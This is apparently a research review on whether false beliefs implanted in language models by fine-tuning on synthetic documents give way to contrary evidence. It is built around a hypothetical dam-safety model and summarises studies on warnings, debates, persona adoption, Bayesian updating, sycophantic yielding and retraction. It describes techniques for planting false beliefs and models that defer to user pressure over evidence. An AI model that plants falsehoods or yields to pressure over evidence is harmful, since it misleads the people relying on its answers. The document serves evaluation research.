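Leaving out ambiguous answers is a reasonable way to check whether a model has absorbed a statement, but it can hide the effect of contrary evidence. Suppose a model fine-tuned on texts that call a dam safe answers "safe" 90 times out of 100 and "unsafe" 10 times. After it reads a report of cracks in the dam, 45 answers are "safe", 5 are "unsafe" and 50 advise closing the road until someone inspects the wall. If the judge labels those 50 as ambiguous and the tester drops them, the model scores 90 per cent both times, although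 half of its answers have changed for the better. Answers that withhold judgement therefore need to be counted separately.

Refusals cause a similar problem. When asked about events after the model's training data ended, Slocum's fine-tuned models declined to answer about 20 per cent of the time and the starting model about 50 per cent, so their scores cover different shares of the questions.

The judge also needs a rule for answers that never mention the disputed point. When Slocum's team asked about the consequences of a statement, they told the judge to treat silence about the false version as agreement with the true one, because a model that has never heard of a surprising falsehood won't mention it. For rough numerical estimates, they told the judge to label such silence ambiguous, because an estimate of a bakery's costs can leave out oven temperatures for many reasons. The same answer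 about the dam could therefore count as "unsafe" under one rule and ambiguous under the other, so a tester who chooses the rule after reading the answers can pick the one that gives the result they want.

The wording of the question, the temperature and the number of samples should also stay fixed. Sturgeon and colleagues drew only one answer per exchange, at a temperature of 0.7, which was enough because they tested 120 statements for each of 15 historical characters. A tester asking about one dam has only one statement to test, and will need many samples and several wordings of the question to get an equally stable result.

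### Warnings, critiques and debates

Slocum and colleagues have published some of the most extensive tests of this kind. They implanted their 24 false statements in Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. Nine of the statements were egregious, five were subtle, five were about events before the end of the model's training data, and five were about events after it. They then challenged each resulting model in several ways and compared its answers with its unchallenged answers to the same kind of open-ended question.

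One challenge was a standing instruction that began with the warning "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. It lowered agreement substantially in the prompted models, but only slightly in the models trained on synthetic documents.

One of the false statements concerned Kansas, where voters in August 2022 rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the false version, the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent. After the warning, the fine-tuned model repeated the false result and margin, while the prompted model corrected its answer and reported the defeat.

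The researchers tried warnings ranging from a general request for scrutiny to a notice that someone had fine-tuned the model to believe something false. More specific warnings had somewhat more effect, but the fine-tuned models still changed little. The team also trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before implanting the false statements, and pasted the post into the prompt for others. Neither step reduced agreement with the false statements. Surrounding the question with up to ten distracting clauses did not reduce it either, which suggests that the false answers were more than a reflex to a direct question.

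A warning gives the model a reason to change its answer but doesn't supply the correct one. In the Kansas case, the starting model had already learned the real result, as the prompted model's correction shows. The starting model probably hasn't learned the correct facts about an obscure dam. Even if the fine-tuned dam model gave a warning full weight, its only information about the wall could still be what it learned from the 2,000 reports.

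In another test, the researchers showed a model an answer that supported the false statement, told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was wrong. The fine-tuned models usually failed to find the falsehood unless it was among the least plausible. The Kansas model raised a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban, then concluded again that the amendment had passed. Models were sometimes moderately better at spotting the error when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves.

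Models trained on the egregious statements were sometimes inconsistent. One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Used alone, the two tasks would have led testers to opposite conclusions about whether the model believed the law.

Asking for a critique is a leading question because it implies that there is an error, so some models may reject a true statement just as readily. Tests that use this challenge on the dam model should therefore include requests to critique a correct passage, and a count of how often the model rejects it.

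The researchers also instructed a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to argue against the false statement over four turns, point out contradictions and persuade its opponent. The fine-tuned models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade Sonnet with supporting details from their training documents, while the prompted models often gave in.

The Kansas debate shows how weak some of the arguments were. The opponent argued that a margin of 52 to 48 was too narrow to have immediate legal consequences, although a narrow majority has the same legal effect as a large one. The opponent never gave the real result. The fine-tuned model replied that high turnout in conservative rural counties had carried the amendment, which was false but did answer the objection. Faced with similar arguments, the prompted model eventually apologised and conceded that its story was inconsistent. The fine-tuned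 model's firmness here does little to show that it ignores evidence, because it was given hardly any. If anything, the prompted model conceded too easily, even though doing so brought it closer to the truth.

In a related test, researchers pointed out facts that conflicted with the implanted statement. This is a better challenge because the facts are real. The models still kept their answers, often saying that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", which is vague enough to allow for both the fact and the falsehood.

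In the hardest test of the egregious falsehoods, the model read the full true account and the full false account together and had to reason about which was more likely. Neither the fine-tuned nor the prompted models agreed much with the falsehoods in this test, even though many had endorsed them when asked open questions. Seeing the true account spelled out seems to matter a great deal when the original model already had strong reasons to prefer it.

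Larger models were no more resistant to the more plausible falsehoods. Across several families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models agreed with six implanted statements at least as much as smaller ones did. In the side-by-side test, their agreement increased with size. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning text. But the most capable models they tested were from the GPT-4.1 series, and models have advanced a good deal since then.

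### A contrary document from a web search

The experiment closest to the engineer's situation is in an appendix to the same paper. The researchers set up a model as an agent with a web search tool, asked it an open-ended question about the implanted statement, and wrote the start of its response, in which it called the search tool and received a detailed account of the true version. The model then finished the response.

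Agreement with the implanted statement fell substantially after the models read one document. The same models had kept their answers through warnings, contradictions and four turns of debate.

A control experiment makes this look less like a healthy response to evidence. Slocum and colleagues repeated the test on the starting model, which had never learned the false statement, but this time the search tool returned a document supporting the falsehood. The starting model often adopted it, even though it had previously known the truth. For most types of statement, the supporting document moved the starting model towards the false answer about as far as the contrary document moved the fine-tuned model towards the true one. They conclude that the drop came mainly from a general sensitivity to authoritative claims in the prompt, whether or not those claims are true.

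Another reading of the same comparison is that fine-tuning did not make the models unusually resistant to contrary evidence, at least when it came in documents. The documents displaced the implanted statements about as easily as they displaced what the starting model had learned in pretraining. We would expect that similarity if the implanted statements had become part of the model's ordinary knowledge.

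The effect of the account also depended on its source. The account changed the model's answers least when given as a standing instruction and most when it appeared on a web page returned by the search tool. Accounts from users fell in between, and had more effect when the user sounded more confident or claimed more authority. A full account from any of these sources still changed the answers substantially, and much more than the warnings or the arguments did. This is probably in part because it gave the model a complete alternative answer, which the Kansas debater never did.

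These results suggest that the dam model should change its answer if the engineer pastes in a detailed report that calls the dam unsafe. If it doesn't, its behaviour is unusual compared with that of Slocum's models, and the tester should look for a specific cause. But a changed answer would not show that the model had assessed the cracks. The document in the web search experiment described a world in which the true version held, so the model could find the right answer in the text without inferring anything. The tester would learn more by removing the verdict from the report, so that the model would have to infer it from the other details.

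### Longer reasoning

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning might reveal a conflict between an implanted statement and other things the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, using six implanted statements: two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the end of its training data.

The researchers lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways. They asked it for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, or told it to think as if it had anywhere from five seconds to a full working day. They also set an exact token budget, cutting off reasoning that ran too long and blocking the end-of-reasoning marker when the reasoning was too short. In every version, they told the model to think critically about how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted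 other facts.

None of the four methods consistently reduced agreement with the false statements. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model had begun to repeat itself. When they gave it the true and false accounts side by side, longer reasoning still made little difference.

The model switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious statements, but away from it on plausible ones. In one example, the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice for baking cakes, weighed this against the 450°F it had learned from the synthetic documents, and settled on 450°F.

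Slocum and colleagues suggest that implanted statements may really be robust to longer reasoning, or that current models may not have been trained to use reasoning to question what they have learned. If the second explanation is right, the result would be temporary if developers began to train that skill. The researchers think developers are likely to do so to some extent, since it would improve models' judgement, but they also suggest that questioning deeply held facts may be useful too rarely for developers to train it heavily.

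Neither explanation directly addresses contrary evidence, because the experiment gave the model more time to reason but no new information. A person who has read 2,000 favourable reports about a dam and nothing else about it could think all day and still have no reason to change their mind. A more useful test for the engineer would give the model the crack measurements and vary how long it reasons about them.

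### Belief or role-play

A model might keep its answer when challenged because it treats the statement as true, or because it has learned a role in which it is supposed to say so. Researchers disagree about how well existing tests can distinguish between these explanations.

Slocum and colleagues interpret the resistance to pressure as a sign that fine-tuning on synthetic documents produces beliefs that persist on reflection, while prompting does not really change what a model believes. Their best evidence comes from the model they told to pretend. It gave the false answer very reliably when the questions were straightforward, but performed poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. In situations where a false answer would cause real harm, it also agreed much less with the subtle falsehoods and the false past events than the fine-tuned models did. Internal measurements showed a similar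 difference, with the warning about false training lowering the truth probe's score more for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones.

This argument has a gap, because the pretending model has the instruction to pretend in its prompt, and a later instruction to be honest can cancel it. A model that learned a role through fine-tuning has no such instruction in its prompt. It might therefore keep up the pretence under scrutiny, even though the control model did not.

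Sturgeon's team tested roles that models had learned in training. They put a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, then responded with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They recorded how often the model stood by the claim and how often it used the claim to answer a further question. They tested both fine-tuning on 300 answers in a historical figure's voice and a more thorough method called character training. Character training trains a model towards a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then on self-descriptions in that voice. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

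| Training | Stood by the claim | Used the claim | Rise in truth probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a character's voice | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| Training that caused general misbehaviour | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The last row covers different statements, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others. Still, the table partly fills the gap in Slocum's argument. A role learned from 300 answers mostly collapsed after a single challenge, as the pretending model did. A role learned through character training usually held, even though the truth probe moved less than half as far as it did after the training that caused misbehaviour. A role can therefore hold under challenge even when the change inside the network is fairly small.

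*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes models trained on about 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood, and that the belief is wrong. A model that simply learned the facts in these documents should treat the statement as false and avoid it. A model that predicts what a character called Qwen3 would say should repeat the falsehood when its prompt identifies it as Qwen3.

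After training on documents that said Qwen3 held false beliefs, the models sometimes repeated those beliefs themselves. With harmless biochemical falsehoods, they usually did so more often when the prompt called them Qwen3 than when it called them Claude, and most often when it asked them to play the role of Qwen3. They repeated harmful falsehoods much less. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the models reported that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not adopt it. The models took about 500 training steps to reach a certain rate of repeating the error when they answered without written reasoning, and more than 3,000 when they reasoned in writing. The researchers consider this a mostly negative result for the idea that the model is predicting a character, because they had thought it plausible that the models would adopt the falsehoods much more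 strongly. The adoption they did see may also have another cause, since a prompt that says "you are Qwen3" could work as an instruction to act like Qwen3.

Models trained on documents that assert a falsehood tended to keep it even when it could hurt someone, while models trained on documents that attribute the falsehood to a character were much more reluctant. This resembles the difference between believing something and acting. A tester could check for it in the dam example by asking whether a school group may camp directly below the wall tonight. The tester would also need to ask the model before fine-tuning, since it might advise against camping below any dam.

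*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that finding out what a model believes after synthetic document fine-tuning is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes, so worries about role-play and changes of context remain. How much a belief depends on context probably has more to do with its content than with how the model acquired it. The gravity model's behavior fits this well. The inverse cube law conflicts with a large body of physics that the model learned in pretraining, and changing the question was enough to make the model use that physics again. A claim about the safety of one dam conflicts with very little, so the dam model may well be more consistent than the gravity model, whether or not its training was sound.

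The tester should ask the questions with the firm's usual prompt, with no prompt, and with a prompt that gives the model another name and employer. If the model calls the dam safe only when it is the firm's assistant, it has probably learned from the 2,000 reports what the firm's assistant says.

### Broader conclusions and graded evidence

The false statements in Slocum's study are mostly isolated facts, which the researchers name as a limitation. They did not test large systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about what is good or right. A narrow corpus can easily teach something broader than its target conclusion. The dam reports, for example, might teach the model that this operator maintains its structures well. The model could then accept that one wall has cracks, call the dam unsafe, and still answer as if the operator's other dams were sound. Testing it only with contrary evidence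 about the wall would not reveal this. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* gives some reason to test such connections separately. In its experiments, documents about contested subjects changed the models' answers to direct questions but not to loosely related ones.

The published challenges, such as a debate, a warning and a web page, also differ in length, source, tone and how much they count against the statement. This makes it hard to tell whether a model changed its answer because the evidence was strong or because the text looked authoritative.

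The dam allows a cleaner design because the tester can write one inspection report and change only its findings, from an intact wall to a hairline crack, then a crack that widens each month, then a crack with muddy water running through it. The tester keeps the inspector's name, the length and the tone the same, and leaves out any verdict. The starting model should call the dam safe less often as the findings get worse. If the fine-tuned model does the same from a higher starting rate, the findings still affect its verdict, even if most of its answers remain "safe". They are not affecting its verdict if it answers "safe" equally often for the hairline crack and the muddy water.

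## Measuring how far an answer moves and how far it should

Suppose the engineer runs the graded test, and the fine-tuned model calls the dam safe slightly less often with each worse report. The findings affect its answers, but perhaps not enough. The usual score, which counts how often a model changes its answer, can't be used to determine this, because good evidence should sometimes leave an answer unchanged and a model can change its answer for a bad reason.

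### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should change a probability. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(report | safe) / P(report | unsafe)

Suppose the dam model gives "safe" a probability of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1. The engineer then pastes in a report that is 20 times more likely if the dam is unsafe than if it is safe. The odds should fall to 49/20 = 2.45 to 1, a probability of 0.71, so the model should be considerably less confident but still answer "safe".

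If it moves only to 0.97, it has used some of the evidence but not much. Logarithms give a fair measure of how much, because a report of a given strength should change the log odds by the same amount from any starting point:

share of evidence used = (ln odds before − ln odds after) / ln 20

For a move from 0.98 to 0.97, this is (3.89 − 3.48) / 3.00, or about 14 per cent.

| Probability of "safe" after the report | Likelier answer | Share of evidence used |
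|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Safe | 0% |
| 0.97 | Safe | 14% |
| 0.71 | Safe | 100% |
| 0.30 | Unsafe | 158% |

A score that counts changed answers marks the first three rows as failures and the last as a success. But the model in the third row responded exactly as it should, and the model in the last row overreacted.

A second, independent report of the same strength should divide the odds by 20 again, to about 0.12, a probability of 0.11. A model that uses 14 per cent of each report would still be at about 0.96. Two reports therefore let a tester identify a model that updates too little, even if the tester sees only "safe" and "unsafe". With one report, the tester would need about 3,800 sampled answers with the report and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of telling 0.97 from 0.98 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Reading the token probabilities directly is better where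 the software allows it.

The second report has to be independent, because one that only rewords the first adds no evidence and should leave the model at 0.71. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) examines this in models that answer from retrieved documents. When the documents conflicted, paraphrased copies lost influence faster than distinct documents did, as they should, but repetition still affected the answers somewhat.

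A model can use the evidence fully and still have started from an unreasonable probability. If extra epochs had pushed the dam model's starting probability to 0.9999, a perfect updater starting there would need four such reports, instead of two, to fall below even odds.

### Finding the right size of update

One way to get the factor of 20 is to prompt the model for it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) prompted models for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last number from the others, so the gap between the calculated value and the model's answer measures inconsistency. They used forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgements and judgements of cultural acceptability. With no outside opinion in the prompt, the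 typical gap ranged from 20 percentage points in GPT-4o mini to 45 in Mistral 7B.

The tester can run this check without knowing the truth, which is useful for disputed questions, but it has a weakness for a narrowly fine-tuned model. If the dam reports mention cracks and always dismiss them, the model may have learned that cracks are as common in safe dams as in unsafe ones. Ignoring the new report would then be consistent with the model's own likelihoods. The tester should also take likelihoods from the starting model and, better still, from someone who knows about dams.

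In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by stating the strength of the evidence in the prompt. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it the choice and accuracy of a second, fictitious model. Suppose the first model is 80 per cent confident in its choice and the second, with an accuracy of 70 per cent, disagrees. The odds that the first model is right should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7, a probability of 0.63.

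Gemma 3 12B moved much further than this. When it could not see its earlier answer, its change in confidence averaged 2.58 times the Bayesian amount after opposing advice and 1.10 times after supporting advice. Even when the adviser was only 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than chance on a question with two options, the model switched its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 0.77.

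Seeing its own earlier answer made the model less likely to change its mind. Across all conditions, it changed its mind in 13.1 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 per cent. When the researchers planted a wrong answer to an easy question in the model's turn, the model usually corrected it, so simple copying can't explain the difference.

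An engineer who asks about the dam before pasting the report may therefore see firmness that the 2,000 reports did not cause. These results also suggest that the starting model may not be a reliable baseline. If it overreacts to contrary advice, fine-tuning could halve its response and bring it closer to the Bayesian amount. The tester should compare the fine-tuned model with both the starting model and the Bayesian calculation.

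### Content and weight

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the dam is safe, how far a given report should move the answer depends only on the current odds. For a rate, it also depends on how many observations the current estimate is based on. If one spillway gate has opened in one of two tests and another in 20 of 40, then with no other information, the chance of opening next time is 0.5 for both. If each gate then opens once more, the first estimate should rise to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

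In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a belief's content as the current prediction and its weight as the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They measured both with coin tosses, for which the correct prediction can be calculated exactly. An observer who initially considers every rate of heads equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of heads.

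The researchers gave a model evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses were heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads, and recorded the model's prediction p. After repeating this with different proportions, they fitted

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is how strongly the old evidence still affects the prediction, S is how strongly the new evidence affects it, and c is a constant. The weight is

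w = m·a / S

For a Bayesian observer, w equals the number of old tosses, as it should. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82 (the extra two in the denominator come from the observer's starting assumption), so w = 16 × 64/16 = 64. Using the ratio of a to S also cancels a common distortion. If a model squeezes all its stated probabilities towards the middle, a and S shrink by the same factor and w stays the same.

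If new observations have no effect on the answer, S is zero and the weight is infinite. This is correct when the model has been explicitly told to treat the coin's rate as fixed, but a model reciting its training texts would produce the same result.

Li's team tested nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model received the same evidence either as a record of every toss or as a summary that gave only the numbers of heads and tails. Both forms carry the same information about the coin, so 64 tosses should count as 64 observations in either. Across the models, they counted as 20 to 53 observations in a record and 9 to 151 in a summary.

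The wording of the question also mattered. The researchers asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the chance of heads on the next toss. The two answers should be equivalent. The table gives the weight of 64 observations in five of the models.

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
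| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Larger models did not come closer to 64 observations. In the three largest, the record and the summary had similar weights when the question was about the next toss, but each was worth only 21 to 32 observations.

The researchers also made a simpler comparison that needs no regression. They picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far with one form as with the other, a difference that the first estimates did not reveal. The larger move came with the summary in four of these models and with the record in the fifth.

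Layout also had a large effect. In three models, sixteen new tosses on their own line clearly changed the prediction, but the same tosses added to the end of the old record's line changed it little or not at all. For the dam, the tester should therefore keep the layout of the new evidence the same, along with its wording.

### Why the weight goes missing

Li and colleagues propose that these models estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer from the text each time, rather than keeping a running count. Some of their other results fit this well. In Llama 3.1 8B, when they blocked the later positions in the prompt from drawing on the first 48 tosses of a record of 64, the weight fell from 14 to 4, even though the network had already processed the last 16 tosses with access to the first 48.

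Reasoning in writing restored the weight that the models gave to new evidence. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Given 64 new observations in either form, they then moved their answers as far as 58 to 67 observations should have moved them. The answers usually followed the written count even when it was wrong, as they did in 179 of 183 such cases for Qwen3.8-27B.

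Some commercial models also came close to 64. Gemini 4 Argon gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, although the researchers could not switch off Claude's reasoning. GPT-6 Sol gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Some language models can therefore weigh evidence in a direct answer, at least when the prompt contains something to count.

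The team also set beliefs by steering, or adding a vector to the network's activations. Their vector was the average difference between activations after records with 75 per cent heads and after records with 25 per cent. Adding it once, at the end of a record, changed the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the change in the two smallest models. Llama 3.1 8B kept at most 12 per cent of it and Qwen3-8B at most 24 per cent, compared with 42 and 43 per cent of the effect of real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered answer in place, so the new evidence removed the change, not the extra text.

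Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently from the other two models, keeping 40 per cent of the change after sixteen tosses when the researchers added the vector at sixteen positions, compared with 29 per cent from a real record. It differs from the other two in both design and generation, so the cause is unclear. The remaining models gave no prediction suitable for this test.

All these beliefs came from prompts or steering. Li's team did not test fine-tuning, and their explanation makes its effect hard to predict. The dam model has no earlier reports in its prompt to draw on, so its belief might be as easy to dislodge as the steered ones in the 8-billion-weight models. But fine-tuning changes the weights that process every token, including those of the new report, so the belief might equally be much harder to dislodge.

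### A version for fine-tuned models

Measuring *a* requires beliefs that rest on different proportions of support. A corpus in which every report concludes "safe" provides only one proportion, so the tester would need several corpora that differ only in that proportion.

For example, each of 2,000 reports could describe one test of a spillway gate. The gate opens in 25 per cent of the reports in one corpus, 50 per cent in another and 75 per cent in a third. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the starting model on each corpus. Then the tester gives every copy sixteen new test results, of which either 25 or 75 per cent are successes, and asks how likely the gate is to open next time.

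Suppose the copies trained on 25 and 75 per cent end up 0.40 apart, while the two sets of new results make a difference of 0.05. Both pairs of proportions differ by 0.5, and dividing each effect by 0.5 gives a = 0.8 and S = 0.1, so w is 16 × 0.8/0.1 = 128. This model gives its training far too little weight, since a Bayesian who had read about 2,000 independent tests would have a weight of 2,000. An engineer might well conclude instead that the model changes its answers too little, because sixteen new tests barely affect it.

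Experiments should vary the number of reports and the number of epochs separately. The weight a model gives the evidence should rise with the number of distinct tests but not with repeated passes through the same tests, though in practice both may well raise it. A third variation could use 1,900 reports that all restate a single test, which should together count as one.

Li and colleagues suggest a related comparison between two models fine-tuned to give the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability. The dam corpus combines both kinds of training, because its reports describe inspections but also repeat a verdict.

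The tester can still measure S with only the original corpus, but a small S is ambiguous. The model may weight its training heavily, or its stated probabilities may hardly respond to anything. Asking about a gate that no training report mentions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Evidence and pressure

An answer can move by the right amount for the wrong reason. For example, the engineer's message might contain the crack report and also mention that the insurer wants the dam declared unsafe. If the model's answer then drops from 0.98 to 0.71, either the report or the insurer's preference could have caused the change.

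In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) separate the effects of evidence and pressure by varying them independently. They wrote 36 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and engineering, each about one fixed statement, and tested versions with evidence, pressure, both or neither. The evidence was a relevant new fact, and the pressure was a request from someone with a stake in the result, with no new fact. Both favoured the same conclusion. When either was absent, a passage of similar form replaced it.

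The models answered by giving a probability, by choosing to oppose, support or remain uncertain, or by recommending an action on a five-step scale. For choices and actions, the score is the share of comparisons in which the answer moved towards the favoured conclusion, minus the share in which it moved away.

| Model and format | Effect of evidence | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, choice | 0.35 | 0.12 |
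| Qwen3-8B, action | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choice | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, action | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen3-8B seems to respond mainly to evidence when it chooses a position, but mainly to pressure when it recommends an action. A tester who asked only whether the dam is safe would judge this model differently from one who asked whether to close the road. When Llama gave probabilities, they moved against the pressure by 8.6 points on average.

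Movement against pressure can also be mistaken for good judgement. When Guo and Cui told Gemma 3 12B to disregard pressure, its average shift in the requested direction fell by 9.0 points, but its total movement rose by 6.7 points because some answers now moved the opposite way. The choice of neutral passage also affected the results. Qwen3-8B appeared to resist pressure in its choices when the passage encouraged careful use of evidence, and to yield when the passage was blander.

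In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured two rates. Unsupported yielding is how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one without evidence. Rational updating is how often it corrects a wrong answer after reading a relevant note. They tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and mathematics.

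| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating | Updating when the user asserts the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Models that yielded less did not update better. Qwen3-8B yielded least and also updated least, and training against yielding often reduced updating further. Yielding is measured on questions the model first answered correctly, and updating on questions it first answered incorrectly. The dam model, which was narrowly fine-tuned, has one target conclusion that is either right or wrong, so a tester can use it to measure only one of the two rates and needs other questions to measure the other.

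### When a person's word is evidence

Some concessions to users are reasonable, because a user's report can be evidence even without a document, as when an engineer standing on the dam reports muddy water. Atwell's team accounted for this by attributing the same opinion either to the user or to a third party. A model that treats opinions as information should respond about equally to both, but every model they tested this way moved further for the user. Compared with no opinion, the user's opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.2 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 in Llama 3.2 1B.

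Going along with the user sometimes brought a model closer to the Bayesian answer. This happened when the model had updated too little and the user's view happened to push it in the right direction. For example, a dam model that updates too little could still reach the Bayesian answer of 0.71 if the engineer sounds worried while pasting the crack report. The tester should repeat the test with a calm message and with one in which the engineer expects good news.

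Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy about facts is mostly a general tendency to give claims in the prompt too much weight. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly before, and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and an apparently credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

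They also tested whether the models were trying to please the user. In one condition the user would see the answer, and in the other only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions.

Models that defer less may also be less responsive in general. In open-weight models, disabling a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. In another test, the models had initially been wrong on half the questions, and on those the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. These rates don't show which model was closer to the right amount of change, which would have to be calculated with Bayes' rule from each model's confidence and the source's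 reliability.

Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. This seems right for the dam. If someone later discovers that the inspector's gauge was faulty, the move from 0.98 to 0.71 was still correct when the model made it.

A model's concession may also last only as long as the conversation that produced it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) pressed models with increasingly insistent false corrections until they accepted one, then asked the original question again with different versions of the conversation history. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases when the history included the full conversation, and in 42 of 46 when it included only the original question and a neutral reply. The differences for the Qwen and DeepSeek models were too small to be conclusive. A tester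 who gets the dam model to say "unsafe" by persisting should ask again in a new conversation that contains only the crack report.

### Withdrawing the support

Evidence can also be retracted. If the inspector withdraws the crack report, the dam model should go back from 0.71 to 0.98. If the operator withdraws the survey that 1,900 of the 2,000 reports restate, the correct response depends on the other 100, which may be enough on their own to justify "safe".

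*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this second kind of case with ten open-weight models. In the simplest task, a model picks one of three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if none has priority, the highest score wins. The model first answers when one candidate has priority, then learns that the priority no longer applies, and answers again. In half the cases, the candidate that had priority also has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same, and in the other half it should change.

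Every model answered almost perfectly before the retraction. Afterwards, accuracy averaged 93.1 per cent when the answer should change and 46.7 per cent when it should stay the same. The models often dropped the correct candidate along with the withdrawn reason, even though the scores were still in the prompt. Both figures are needed because a model that always changed its answer would do well when the answer should change and fail every time it should stay the same.

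The models were also less accurate on two sets of logic problems when the answer should stay than when it should change, scoring 30.9 against 81.3 per cent on one set and 28.6 against 42.3 per cent on the other. On a set of short stories that required keeping track of events, they did somewhat better when the answer should stay. A brief written explanation before the answer raised accuracy in the candidate task from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent where the answer should stay. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence helped much less, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the four tasks.

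In these experiments, the models gave up supported answers too easily, whereas Slocum's fine-tuned models mostly kept the implanted statement when warned that their training had been false. The two results are compatible, because Park's models could read both the withdrawn reason and the remaining ones in the prompt, while a warning about fine-tuning refers to texts that the model can no longer see. To test whether this difference is the cause, a tester could retract the 1,900 reports once with the other 100 pasted into the prompt and once without them. Each version should be run with 100 reports that independently support "safe" and with 100 that do not.

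## When the prompt outweighs training and when it does not

A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. The engineer creates one by showing the dam model an inspection report about a failing wall. Most experiments on these conflicts use simpler facts from pretraining, such as capital cities and film directors. Their results look contradictory because models almost always follow the prompt in some experiments and often ignore it in others.

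### Inside the network

Each layer of a language model in turn adds its output to a set of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and the model computes next-token probabilities from their final values. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the inspection report can affect the answer only through them. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time, and researchers think they supply much of what the model learned in training.

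On the simplest account, some heads copy "cracked" from the report, some feed-forward layers add "safe", and the larger contribution determines the answer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this account on Llama 2 7B Chat in *ReDeEP*. They gave the model accurate documents and compared its truthful answers with its unfaithful ones, which contradicted the document or went beyond it. In 1,006 of 1,024 attention heads, the document content that the head attended to was less closely related to the answer when the answer was unfaithful. The late feed-forward layers also changed the next-token probabilities more in unfaithful answers. Disturbing the copying heads, or amplifying those late layers, disrupted truthful answers more than doing the same to other heads or layers.

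The copying heads had usually attended to the right part of the document. More often, the network lost the information later, while generating the answer. A model could therefore attend to the description of cracks in the inspection report and still answer as if the report were not in the prompt.

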